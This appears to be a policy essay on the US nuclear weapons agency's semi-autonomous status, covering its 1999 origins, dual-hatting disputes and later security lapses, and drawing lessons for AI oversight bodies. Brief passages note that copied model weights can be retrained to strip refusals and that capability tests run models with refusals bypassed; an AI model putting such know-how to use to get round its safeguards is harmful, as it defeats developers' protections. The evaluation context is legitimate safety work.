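# Semi-autonomous security agencies: the record of the US nuclear weapons agency and what it suggests for AI oversight bodies

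## What semi-autonomous status is, and why AI oversight raises the same question

A semi-autonomous agency is a government body that sits inside a cabinet department but has its own head and staff, and takes orders only from the department's top leadership. The main American example is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads from inside the Department of Energy. Congress created it through a 1999 law after a spying scandal at a weapons laboratory, hoping that a separate organisation would keep secrets better than the department had. The NNSA then had years of friction with the department and further security failures.

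People who design government bodies to oversee artificial intelligence now face a similar choice about whether to put such a body inside an existing department, make it a semi-autonomous part of one, or make it independent. The body might test whether a new AI model could help someone build a weapon, or keep a copy of the model under guard.

### Four places to put a government body

The Department of Energy's Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up nuclear waste, is an ordinary office. It takes orders through the department's normal chain of officials and must follow rules set by the headquarters offices for security, safety and personnel. The President can dismiss its head, an assistant secretary, for any reason. The Secretary of Energy has wide power to reorganise such offices. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that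 the office's managers were considering a reorganisation in March 2026 (GAO 2026).

The NNSA belongs to the same department but has different rules. Its Administrator is also an under secretary and is subject to the Secretary's authority. Under the statute as the Department of Energy (2024) reproduces it, the Secretary may delegate that authority only to the Deputy Secretary. The staff below the Administrator are more insulated from the rest of the department. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, NNSA employees answer to the Secretary acting through the Administrator, to the Administrator, or to someone the Administrator designates within the agency. No other department official can direct them or the employees of NNSA's contractors. If the department's security chief wants a weapons plant to change its locks, the chief has to persuade the Secretary or the Administrator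 to order it.

The same part of the code largely bars the Secretary from abolishing, merging or moving NNSA's units. It also forbids dual-hatting, or giving one official posts in both the department and the agency, with exceptions for the Administrator and the head of the naval reactor programme. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrator for Nuclear Security* section, the Administrator runs the agency's budget, security, personnel, contracts and legal work, and may set NNSA policy unless the Secretary disapproves. However, people doing intelligence and counterintelligence work take direction from the Secretary or the Secretary's delegate, and the President can dismiss the Administrator at will. The NNSA therefore has considerable independence from the department's mid-level officials but very little from the Secretary or the President.

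The Environmental Protection Agency is a stand-alone executive agency, with no cabinet secretary above it. The President appoints its administrator and directs the agency. According to vLex's legal reference article *Regulatory Agencies*, the President may also remove the agency's leaders "freely".

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, is a multi-member commission whose five commissioners decide by vote and serve seven-year terms. For most of a century the President could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so nobody could back an order to a commissioner with a threat of dismissal. The Supreme Court ended that protection on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a commissioner whom President Trump had fired over policy. Six justices held that the protection violates the Constitution.

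The ruling concerned one commission, but it probably applies to most of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), written by Congress's policy analysts, concludes that the President can likely now remove members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day. Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts, and the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, but these measures can slow or stop an agency's work. The Court also left room for removal protections at bodies that exercise no executive power, though it is unclear whether an office that only tests AI models and reports the results would qualify.

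A commission is therefore much closer to a stand-alone agency than it was a year ago. The two can still differ, because protection from dismissal was only one part of independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* (2014) listed six common features of independent agencies: protection from dismissal, a multi-member board, freedom to send Congress testimony and proposed legislation without White House clearance, exemption from White House review of new rules, a budget request that goes to Congress unrevised, and the right to use the agency's own lawyers in court. An agency could count as independent without having all six. Congress can grant or withhold most of these powers separately, which is a reason to be wary of arguments that treat "independent" or "semi-autonomous" status as all-or-nothing.

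### The NNSA and its ancestry

The American nuclear weapons programme has occupied all four positions. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* traces it to the Manhattan Engineer District, which the Army set up in 1942 to build the first atomic bombs. After the war Congress handed the work to a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission made warheads, promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors, and critics came to regard the last two jobs as incompatible. In 1974 Congress broke up the commission, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and weapons and research to the Energy Research and Development Administration, a stand-alone agency with a single head.

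Three years later the new Department of Energy absorbed that agency. *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, by Daniel Poneman, the department's deputy secretary from 2009 to 2014, traces this lineage. After the merger, an ordinary office ran weapons work until the NNSA opened in March 2000. The job changed as well as the organisation over this history, because the Cold War ended and explosive testing stopped. The record is therefore not a clean comparison of the four arrangements.

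The weapons program kept relying on contractors through every move. Poneman writes that Roosevelt's government lacked the technical and managerial capacity to build a bomb, so it enlisted firms such as DuPont and Union Carbide to do the work under federal supervision. The NNSA still operates this way. The government owns the sites, and operating contractors (companies or university consortia) run them.

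GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) lists eight such sites. Three laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, design warheads and certify that they still work. Four sites make or assemble materials and parts: Pantex in Texas, Y-12 in Tennessee, the Kansas City campus in Missouri and Savannah River in South Carolina. The eighth, in Nevada, runs experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, because the United States has not carried out a full explosive test since 1992. Besides maintaining the stockpile, the NNSA works against the spread of nuclear weapons, responds to nuclear emergencies and supplies reactors to the Navy.

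Congress gave NNSA $25.4 billion for fiscal year 2026, and a separate law added $3.9 billion, most of it for use in the same year. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, NNSA requests $32.8 billion, including $27.4 billion for warheads and the plants that support them. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would provide less, $27.07 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

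Very little of the money pays for federal supervision. The salaries account is less than 2 percent of the 2027 request, which covers 1,992 federal staff, excluding those who transport warheads and those in the naval programme. About 60,000 contractor workers do the work, so there is roughly one federal official for every thirty of them. In April, Salem (2026), in *NNSA Williams*, reported that the Administrator, Brandon Williams, planned to hire about 100 more federal employees after earlier losses. Poneman, a former deputy secretary writing about the whole department's laboratory workforce, describes the contractors as "supervised (at least theoretically!)" by federal officials. Officials in Washington direct the work through a contract and also depend on that contract for much of what they know about it.

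### What an AI oversight body would do

An AI model that writes software or answers questions is stored as a very long list of numbers, called model weights, which training adjusts until the model's output is useful. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it, and can often retrain it to remove the refusals its developer built in. A government might want to hold weights so that it can test a model away from the developer's own machines, or to keep a dangerous one out of foreign hands.

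A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help with serious harm, such as building weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Testers choose tasks that represent the hard steps of a harmful project and have the model attempt them with its refusals switched off or bypassed. They compare the result with what a specialist, or a novice with a search engine, can do without the model. A high score is a warning, though a step that works on paper may still fail in the lab. Low scores are harder to interpret because better prompts or tools might have improved the model's performance.

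*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos paper, calls for this sort of work on a large scale. It argues that no theory predicts what breakthroughs 100,000 AI agents might make on a supercomputer, so a government that wants to know has to run the experiment.

Work like this needs people who understand AI models and also know about pathogens, warheads or network intrusion. Few people do, and AI companies can pay them more than the civil service can. Even the NNSA, with its settled mission and famous laboratories, struggles to hire and keep staff. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) cites testimony from the NNSA Administrator about a limited applicant pool and high attrition.

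The work also needs secrecy. A good test of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons contains facts about nuclear weapons, and a full account of what a model can do is partly a guide to misusing it. Companies will also want their trade secrets protected. Poneman thinks this need for secrecy favours the Energy Department, which has guarded nuclear secrets for nearly 80 years. He also points to the department's Idaho laboratory, which helps rival reactor companies and assigns separate teams of scientists to keep their information apart. This experience is an asset, but the department's handling of secrets also led Congress to create the NNSA.

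Companies and officials also have reasons to put political pressure on the tester, because a bad test result can delay a valuable product or embarrass a government that has staked its economic policy on AI.

It is hard to meet all of these needs in one place. A department with laboratories and cleared staff can supply expertise and secure rooms, but its leaders may have a policy to defend. The Commerce Department, for instance, houses a federal AI testing centre but also exists to promote American business. A new body outside any department avoids that conflict but has to find its own physicists and build its own secure rooms. Semi-autonomous status seems to offer a department's resources without its interference, and Congress saw it in much the same way in 1999.

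### Where the comparison with warheads breaks down

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and collected the usual objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is hard to detect. Private companies do much of the development, the technology moves fast, and people disagree about how large the risks are. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing in part that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. That seems right, and the case is stronger when comparing two organisations with similar problems of command and secrecy. Some of the differences still matter a good deal when designing an agency.

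The largest difference between nuclear and AI oversight is probably ownership. The government owns the warheads and the sites and pays the people who run them, so the NNSA can write a security rule into a contract. Companies own the leading AI models, and Poneman stresses that the money and the intellectual property are theirs. Unless a law requires access, an AI tester sees only what the companies agree to show.

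A thief can steal model weights by copying a file, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice. Stealing a warhead means getting a heavy object past a guard force of more than 2,200 officers. A warhead's design is a closer parallel to model weights because it is also information. The 1999 scandal was about designs, so this part of the nuclear record is more relevant to AI than a comparison with fences and guards would suggest.

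Speed is the difference between nuclear weapons and AI that is most likely to make the nuclear lessons misleading. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues. Poneman notes that the Energy Department traditionally developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD now release new AI chips every year. A warhead programme can still deliver after losing a year to an argument over who signs a security order, but an AI tester delayed that long may finish evaluating a model after people have stopped using it.

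### Six questions

Two bodies can both be called semi-autonomous and still differ in almost everything that matters. These questions are a better guide than the label to how a body will behave, and they apply to a weapons agency as well as an AI testing centre.

1. **Who can give the body orders?** The statute's answer may be short. The working answer can be longer if other offices control clearances, computer systems or hiring.
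2. **Who can remove its head?** Since *Slaughter* the President nearly always can. It still matters whether a cabinet secretary can as well.
3. **Who controls its money?** A request that passes through a department can shrink there before Congress sees it.
4. **Who checks it?** With one official for every thirty contractor workers, the NNSA leans heavily on contractors' reports about themselves.
5. **Who must be told when something fails?** A wall that keeps orders out can also keep bad news in.
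6. **Does it promote what it polices?** The Atomic Energy Commission did both, and Congress broke it up.

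## The 1999 espionage scandal and the law that created the agency

The spying scandal that led to the NNSA began in 1995, when an American intelligence agency obtained a classified Chinese report describing seven US nuclear warheads. One was the W-88, a compact warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Energy Department's intelligence office started an inquiry into how China had learned about the W-88, which grew into an FBI investigation.

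The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a group of outside advisers to the White House, found that the investigators had examined only one of the seven warheads, only bomb designers at the national laboratories, and only a four-year period. Many government and military offices had held key facts about the W-88 since at least 1983, so the leak could have come from outside the laboratories.

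Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos who worked on weapons computer codes. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, two days after *The New York Times* reported the suspected theft on its front page. In December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified files, many of which he had copied onto portable tapes. They did not charge him with giving anything to China. According to *Disarmament Diplomacy*, his lawyers argued that much of the material was "readily available in open literature".

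Lee spent nine months in jail without bail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge apologised to him in court for how the government had treated him. No one has been convicted of passing the W-88 design to China.

Congress had passed its law a year before the plea, when it was much more alarmed. A House committee led by Christopher Cox and Norm Dicks had concluded that Chinese thefts compromised every type of nuclear weapon then deployed. The House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Energy National Nuclear Security Administration Implementation Plan* (2000) cites that finding as one reason for the reorganisation. The advisory board was more cautious and thought the record supported "plausible inferences—but not irrefutable proof" about who had leaked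 what.

However, the case for reform did not depend on Lee's guilt. The board found that even in June 1999 a disloyal employee could copy secret weapons data to a tape and walk out with it.

### The Rudman panel's diagnosis

President Clinton had asked the board in March 1999 to examine security at the laboratories. Its chairman, the former Republican senator Warren Rudman, led a four-person panel that interviewed more than 100 witnesses and reported in June. The panel thought the guards and fences were mostly good. It found much weaker control over clearances, documents, computers and foreign visitors, and very little counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies.

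The panel blamed a structure in which nobody clearly answered for security. Sandia, for example, dealt with a local office of about 55 federal officials. That office came under another in Albuquerque with about 1,300, and several headquarters offices also monitored Sandia's contracts. At a hearing that June, transcribed in the U.S. Senate's *The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report on DOE* (2000), Rudman told senators that it had taken four years to fix a lock on a door protecting nuclear secrets. He pointed out that Los Alamos had built the first atomic bomb in less than three.

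Officials had also learned to outlast reformers. The department had had nine secretaries in 22 years, and security plans tended to lapse when their sponsors left. Even after President Clinton signed a directive on counterintelligence in February 1998, the department's plan for carrying it out didn't reach the laboratories until March 1999. The panel concluded that the department was "incapable of reforming itself", even under an energetic secretary.

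The panel looked to the National Reconnaissance Office, the semi-autonomous Defense Department agency that buys and operates spy satellites, as a better model. Its security chief set the rules, but line management (the officials who give orders and are responsible for the results) had to carry them out. A breach counted against the director and the managers below, and a contractor that fell short on security could lose part of its fee.

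This is good evidence for clear line management and weaker evidence for semi-autonomy. By the panel's own account, the satellite agency had got into serious trouble over its budget a few years earlier despite being semi-autonomous, partly because of tangled lines of authority. The panel also warned that reorganizing offices would "almost certainly" not be enough, because security depended most on the attitudes of laboratory staff.

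### Two designs and the Secretary's objections

The panel gave Congress two options. The first was a semi-autonomous agency whose director would report only to the Secretary of Energy and also hold the rank of under secretary. Its models were the National Security Agency and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in the Defense Department, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in the Commerce Department. The second was a fully independent agency under the President, like NASA or the National Science Foundation. Under either option, the new agency would have its own lawyers, inspector general, personnel staff, budget and security chief, and would cut its ties to the Energy Department's field offices.

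The panel described the contrast between the Energy Department and bodies such as NASA and DARPA as "a controlled experiment of a sort". That overstates how comparable they were, since neither NASA nor DARPA ran anything like a warhead complex with some 34,000 contract employees. The panel's report stated no preference between a semi-autonomous agency and a fully independent one. Rudman told the Senate that he favoured semi-autonomy, because he thought full independence would put too much distance between the weapons laboratories and the department's other scientists.

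Bill Richardson, the Energy Secretary, said at the same hearing that he could accept 38 of the panel's 43 recommendations. He objected mainly to the separate agency. He argued that a Secretary who had to answer for the weapons programme needed full authority over it, and that officials with their own lawyers and budget staff could undermine that authority. He also feared a "Berlin Wall" between weapons work and the unclassified science that drew good researchers to the laboratories.

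Another objection was that only part of the department's security problem lay in the weapons complex. Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant that the department was cleaning up, held plutonium, and Argonne, a science laboratory in Illinois, did classified research. Both would stay outside the new agency, so separate security rules for the weapons sites would not improve security at either.

Richardson's most serious objection was that the security chief would have a conflict of interest if he reported to the head of the weapons agency, whose operations he was supposed to check. Richardson said that managers who had to choose between spending on weapons work and spending on security had usually chosen weapons work. He wanted the security and counterintelligence chiefs to report directly to him, and had just hired Eugene Habiger, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, as the department's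 "security czar".

Rudman replied that Richardson would probably be gone in about 18 months and that the next Secretary would have other worries. His panel had already explained why Habiger might struggle as czar. Habiger would head a staff office, which sets rules or advises but does not run the mission. A new Field Management Council would have to approve any policy he wanted to issue. He had no seat on the council, and most of its members were the programme managers his rules would bind.

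Both men had valid concerns. Rudman worried that line managers would ignore a security office outside their chain of command, as they often had in the past at the department. Richardson worried that an office inside the chain would be too lenient with its own boss. A reorganisation that fixes one of these problems can easily make the other worse.

By the end of the hearing, Rudman was willing to let the department keep functions such as the inspector general, but he still insisted on a separate agency. Richardson accepted one in July, after senators agreed to more departmental control. *Conferees agree to set up new weapons agency at DOE* (Saldarini, 1999) reported that House and Senate negotiators settled on a semi-autonomous agency in August. Their version gave it more independence than Richardson had accepted, and he threatened to recommend a veto. According to the Arms Control Association's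 *Congress Approves DOE Reorganization; Clinton Leaves Control With Energy Secretary*, he backed down because the agency was part of a popular defence bill that also raised military pay.

### What the law provides

The new agency's charter was Title XXXII of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000, which Clinton signed on 5 October 1999. It is now chapter 41 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Congress has amended it several times, and some of the changes bear directly on the argument between Rudman and Richardson.

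Section 2401 establishes a "separately organized agency" within the Department of Energy. The law does not define the phrase, so its meaning depends on the powers and prohibitions in the sections that follow. Section 2401 also requires the agency to meet the military's needs for warheads while protecting workers, the environment and classified information. Congress thus made a single Administrator responsible for both production and its safety and security.

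Section 2402 sets out the Administrator's powers. Under its rule on policy, an NNSA policy stands by default until the Secretary rejects it, so a Secretary who is busy or undecided leaves it in force.

Section 2410 shields NNSA staff and contractors from orders by the department's other officials. It also expressly protects the right of laboratories and plants to send technical findings to the department, the President or Congress, because Congress did not want the limit on outside orders to block that kind of information.

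Section 2422 gives the NNSA its own security office and partly addresses Richardson's worry about conflicts of interest. The Secretary appoints the office's chief from candidates whom the Administrator recommends. The chief reports to the Administrator but has direct access to the Secretary, and so can raise a problem that the Administrator does not want to hear about, though only by bypassing the person who runs the agency.

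Another security rule, in section 2421, requires procedures for promptly telling the Administrator about serious problems with classified information. It does not require anyone to tell the Secretary, and a later theft of personnel data went unreported to the department's leaders.

Section 2425 requires anyone who uses an NNSA computer to consent in writing to searches by investigators while they have access and for three years afterwards. The requirement seems to respond to a failure in the Lee investigation. The advisory board had found that Lee signed waivers in 1995 allowing the government to monitor his work computers, but that the FBI did not learn of them for years.

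The law also gives the NNSA its own general counsel and requires the President's budget to list its funding separately. To help it hire experts, Congress let it fill some technical posts outside the normal civil service rules, originally up to 300 and now up to 1,200. The agency did not get its own inspector general, and the department's inspector general and safety and security inspectors stayed outside it.

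Counterintelligence has changed most. The 1999 law created a separate NNSA office for it, alongside the one in the department. Congress later put this work under the Secretary or the Secretary's delegate, which is close to what Richardson had asked for. Ordinary security, such as guards, locks and document control, still goes through the Administrator.

### How a security rule reaches a laboratory

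Suppose the department's security chief wants a new rule at Los Alamos requiring two people to be present whenever anyone copies classified files to a portable drive. Under the current law, the rule would go through roughly the following steps.

1. **The department's chief takes the idea to the NNSA's security chief.** Their staffs can talk freely. If they agree, the Administrator can adopt the rule without involving the Secretary. If the NNSA's chief refuses, the department's chief cannot overrule the refusal.
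2. **The department's chief appeals to the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary.** They are the only department officials outside the NNSA who can settle the matter. The rule may wait behind an oil crisis or a budget fight.
3. **The Secretary hears the Administrator's side and decides.** The Administrator may argue that the rule will delay warhead work, or that an existing NNSA policy already covers the risk. That policy stays in force unless the Secretary disapproves it.
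4. **The Administrator gives the order within the NNSA.** The agency's security chief turns it into detailed requirements, and the managers of the weapons programme and the local field office have to make room for them. The rule now competes with production deadlines for money and staff.
5. **The field office directs the operating contractor.** If the rule adds work that the contract does not cover, the two sides may have to negotiate a change. Clinton's 1998 directive had run into this step, since it required the department to amend the laboratories' contracts to add counterintelligence goals.
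6. **Department inspectors check whether Los Alamos is following the rule.** They can report a failure to the Secretary but cannot order anyone to fix it. If the NNSA disagrees with them, the dispute goes back to the second step.

The last problem came up almost as soon as the agency opened. Gary Jones of the General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, described it to a House panel in March 2000 in *Views on DOE's Plan to Establish the National Nuclear Security Administration* (Jones 2000). Jones said the department's oversight office feared that the NNSA could ignore its findings unless the Secretary stepped in. The office tried to rewrite a department order to make the NNSA correct the security problems it found. Jones warned that this requirement might itself break the new law, because it could put NNSA staff under the direction of people outside the agency.

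The House committee defended this route. Staff who disagreed would take the dispute to the Secretary and the Administrator, and would get back one clear order. This is simpler than the old system, in which a laboratory might get conflicting instructions from several offices, but every serious disagreement needs the personal attention of one of two very busy people. A Secretary who cares about security can get a lot done this way, though the Rudman panel had expected that most secretaries would not care much about it.

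A counterintelligence order can now bypass the Administrator. The NNSA's chain of command therefore depends on whether a task counts as catching spies or guarding secrets, though the Lee case involved both tasks.

### The signing statement and the officials with two jobs

Clinton signed the law and tried to limit its effect on the same day. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1999), he objected to provisions that "purport to isolate" NNSA staff and contractors from outside direction. He argued that a cabinet secretary could not be accountable for a programme without the legal authority to run it. He also complained that the law duplicated offices the department already had, and noted that the attorneys general of more than 40 states feared it would weaken environmental rules at the weapons sites.

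Clinton then told Richardson to perform all the duties of the NNSA Administrator "until further notice". He also told him to have department officials also serve in the matching NNSA posts as far as the law allowed, an arrangement called dual-hatting. Clinton indicated that he wanted Congress to amend the law before he chose an Administrator.

His complaint about authority was partly right. The law left the Secretary in charge, and Government Executive's *Clinton approves military pay raise, new DOE agency* (1999) quoted it as making the agency's head "subject to the authority, direction and control of the Secretary". But the Secretary could no longer exercise that control through the department's staff. This was a real loss for someone running a department with an $18 billion budget and many other duties, though Congress had intended it.

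Members of Congress were furious. Senator Pete Domenici, who had helped draft the legislation, called the move "an absolute frontal attack". Floyd Spence, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, warned Clinton that it would strengthen support for taking the weapons programme out of the department altogether. Spence set up a special panel led by Mac Thornberry to watch how the department carried out the law.

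The department sent Congress its implementation plan in January 2000. Under the plan, the department's security chief, counterintelligence chief and general counsel would also hold the same jobs at the NNSA. Jones found that almost everyone in an important post created by the law would have two jobs, including the deputy administrators for weapons and nonproliferation. The department argued that this would keep policies consistent and help the two organisations respond together in an emergency. Richardson also defended the arrangement by saying it was limited to fewer than 20 posts, according to Route Fifty's *Hill blasts DOE security* (2000).

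Only a few posts were dual-hatted, but they were the important ones. If the department's security chief was also the NNSA's, the department could give orders inside the agency without going through the Administrator. The Congressional Research Service, whose lawyers advised Thornberry's panel, concluded that filling the new posts with officials from the matching department offices would be "plainly contrary to the letter and intent of the law". Jones also thought dual-hatting went against Congress's intent.

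Some confusion over who reported to whom also remained. Lawrence Livermore would still report administratively through an Oakland office that belonged to the department's science programme. The Rudman panel had wanted to remove such field offices from the chain of command. The NNSA did not close its operations offices until December 2002, according to GAO, and in 2014 a congressional panel still found poor relations between headquarters and the field.

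John Spratt, a South Carolina Democrat on Thornberry's panel, dissented, arguing that the law itself had muddled authority by adding another layer of bureaucracy. The text of the law partly supported him, because it created two legal offices and two security offices in one department without fully explaining how each pair should work together. Dual-hatting was a practical answer to that problem, but it brought back the departmental control that Congress had voted to remove.

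The NNSA opened on 1 March 2000 without a confirmed leader. Clinton nominated John Gordon, an Air Force general and deputy director of the CIA, only that month, according to Government Executive's *DOE accused of undermining autonomy of nuke agency* (2000). Gordon later recalled in *Statement of John A. Gordon* (2001) that Thornberry's panel had expressed "cautious optimism" about the agency that October.

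Congress still tightened the law on 27 October 2000, adding section 2409, which limits the Secretary's power to reorganise the NNSA. It also added an explicit ban on dual-hatting to section 2410 and barred the government from paying anyone who breaks it. After that, a Secretary who wanted the department's security chief to also run security at the NNSA would have to ask Congress to change the law.

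## Security lapses and the unreported data theft, 2000 to 2007

By 2005 the NNSA had its own offices for security, counterintelligence and computing, as Congress had intended. That year officials discovered that a hacker had broken into an unclassified computer system at the agency's service centre in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and copied a file on 1,502 people who worked for the NNSA. Samuel Bodman, the Secretary of Energy, did not learn about the stolen file until June 2006.

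Accounts differ on when the break-in happened. GAO placed it in mid-2005. Route Fifty's *Energy ups security efforts after loss of employee data* (2006), relying on the *Albuquerque Journal*, dated it to June 2004 and reported that a department cybersecurity team noticed an unusual data transmission in August or September 2005.

The file listed names, Social Security numbers, employer codes and security clearance levels. Most of the people on it worked for contractors. Linton Brooks, who had run the NNSA since 2003, told Congress that it seemed to be a routine list for updating clearances and that he knew of no evidence of misuse. But a list of people with nuclear clearances could help a foreign intelligence service choose its targets, and officials handled the theft as a counterintelligence matter.

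### Who knew, and when

Most of the public evidence comes from a House hearing on 9 June 2006 and an inquiry that Bodman requested the same day. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Cyber Security Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2006) transcribes the hearing. The department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, summarised the inquiry in his office's *Special Inquiry Report Relating to the Department of Energy's Response* (2006).

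| Who | When they learned about the stolen file |
|---|---|
| Brooks, NNSA Administrator | Late September 2005, from the NNSA's counterintelligence chief |
| Tom Pyke, the department's chief information officer from November 2005 | 7 June 2006 |
| The department's intelligence and counterintelligence director, also from November 2005 | June 2006 |
| David Garman, the under secretary for energy, science and environment | 7 June 2006 |
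| Bodman | About 7 June 2006 |
| The House subcommittee | 8 June 2006, the night before its hearing |
| The 1,502 workers | June 2006, after the hearing |

Some of these people knew about the attack but not the stolen file. Pyke had heard about a series of sophisticated intrusions soon after he arrived. Brooks testified that Bodman had known about the incident but not what the hacker took. Friedman's staff interviewed 46 people and found nobody who remembered giving Bodman or his deputy the details before June 2006, though some recollections conflicted.

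### How officials explained the silence

Brooks blamed the split between two counterintelligence offices, one in the department and one in the NNSA. He said Pyke's office was responsible for keeping hackers out, but counterintelligence took over the case once a hacker got in. Each counterintelligence office had apparently assumed the other had told the department's leaders. Brooks said he had learned only that week that Bodman did not know. He also said there was a reason for not warning the workers, but would give it only in closed session.

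Brooks testified that he met the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary once or twice on an average day. Joe Barton, the Texas Republican who chaired the full committee, then called the explanation about the two offices "hogwash" and urged Brooks to resign. Brooks conceded that he should have made sure Bodman knew.

Department officials described having little control over the NNSA. Barton asked Pyke, who was responsible for cybersecurity across the department, whether he could make Brooks do anything. Pyke answered, "No, sir." Garman said the people involved were outside his chain of command, and that the department had not always made clear that line managers were responsible for computer security.

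Friedman called the department's handling of the theft "largely dysfunctional". He blamed questionable judgement by managers, confusion about who was responsible, poor communication and weak follow-up, and said the "bifurcated" structure of the NNSA and the department had made things worse. Brooks told the inquiry that he took full responsibility for not making sure Bodman was briefed, but Friedman found that seven other senior officials shared some of the blame. The full report is classified, so the public cannot tell how many of the seven worked for the department.

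Bodman responded the next day in *Statement by Secretary Bodman on Receiving DOE's Inspector General's Special Inquiry Report* (2006). He apologised to the workers and announced a reprimand for one senior employee, whom he did not name. CBS News later reported that Brooks had received a reprimand over the theft. Bodman also ordered the NNSA's head to set up a system for promptly informing the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary and six department offices. He wanted the department to work as "a single, cohesive unit", which was nearly the opposite of what Congress had asked for in 1999.

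### How far semi-autonomy was to blame

The law allowed Brooks to tell Bodman about the break-in. It restricts who can give orders to NNSA staff, not what the Administrator can tell the Secretary, and Brooks testified that Bodman had clearance for everything Brooks knew. The NNSA also did not hide the break-in from the whole department. According to Brooks's testimony, Pyke's own systems had revealed the loss of the file.

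The conflict between the two counterintelligence offices is a better reason to blame the structure, because the 1999 law created the second office. GAO found that they had quarrelled for years. The NNSA's office wanted to concentrate on preventing leaks, while the department's concentrated on investigating them. The offices also shared headquarters staff whom the department paid and evaluated.

One of their disputes was about a policy on sharing counterintelligence information. The NNSA's office spent almost a year seeking the department's agreement, then issued the policy alone on 12 August 2005. The department's office demanded that it withdraw the policy, but embraced it the following April. The two offices were disagreeing about how to share information during the same months when each supposedly relied on the other to tell the Secretary.

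Friedman was probably right to treat the structure as a complication and not the main cause. With a single counterintelligence office, one official would clearly have had the job of telling Bodman about the theft. But Brooks could have told Bodman about it himself at any of their daily meetings.

Congress reluctantly merged the two counterintelligence offices under the department in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2007. The House and Senate negotiators doubted that the department had ever faithfully carried out the original design, and noted that the merger would restore the arrangement in place during the counterintelligence failures of the 1990s. They set the merger to expire in 2010, but counterintelligence still answers to the Secretary.

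### The missing hard drives of 2000

Los Alamos had meanwhile also suffered three embarrassing lapses. The first was discovered on the evening of 7 May 2000, when the NNSA was less than ten weeks old. As a wildfire approached the laboratory, members of a nuclear emergency response team went to move their equipment out of a vault and found that a bag that should have held two hard drives was empty. According to Arms Control Today, the drives contained technical information on American and Russian nuclear weapons.

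The worker who found the empty bag replaced the missing drives with drives from another kit, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Energy officials about missing data* (2000). The fire closed the laboratory the next day. Staff returned on 22 May, started searching two days later and told the laboratory's director, John Browne, on 31 May. The fire explains about two weeks of the delay in telling him, but not the nine days after staff returned.

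Nobody could say when the drives had disappeared. Browne (2000) told Congress in *Testimony of John C. Browne* that the last formal audit had been in early January and that he had little confidence in two reported sightings in April. The FBI thought the drives had probably disappeared in March, according to Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000). Twenty-six people had unrestricted access to the vault, and Browne admitted that one of them could have taken the drives home and copied them.

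On 16 June investigators found the drives behind a photocopier, in a room that searchers had already checked repeatedly (Los Angeles Times, *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*). Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told senators that staff had not followed the department's security procedures (*Prepared Statement of Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson*, 2000). The laboratory moved to discipline some of those involved. Broad reported that John Gordon, the NNSA's new head, treated the punishments as a matter for Los Alamos and the University of California, which ran the laboratory.

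The drives' disappearance was a poor test of semi-autonomy because, under the dual-hatting plan, Eugene Habiger was security chief for both the department and the NNSA. This arrangement was close to the departmental control that Richardson had wanted.

### The 2004 shutdown over disks that never existed

In July 2004 Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing, and at about the same time a laser accident there partially blinded a student. Laboratory officials said employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what happened, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). The director, Peter Nanos, suspended all but critical work. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham then suspended work with removable classified media at every department site, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach*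 (2004).

The department concluded in a review that the disks had never existed, although someone had recorded bar codes for them, according to the Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). The FBI investigated and reached the same conclusion. The laboratory later said it might have solved the mystery quickly if two employees had not falsified an inventory sheet, according to the Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*.

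Most low-risk work resumed within about a month, but some hazardous work did not fully resume until May 2005. The laboratory put the cost at $121 million, and the NNSA calculated an upper limit of $370 million. GAO trusted neither figure, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown. The shutdown had some benefit, since review teams found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, including over 400 that they wanted fixed before work restarted. Almost all the delayed programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005.

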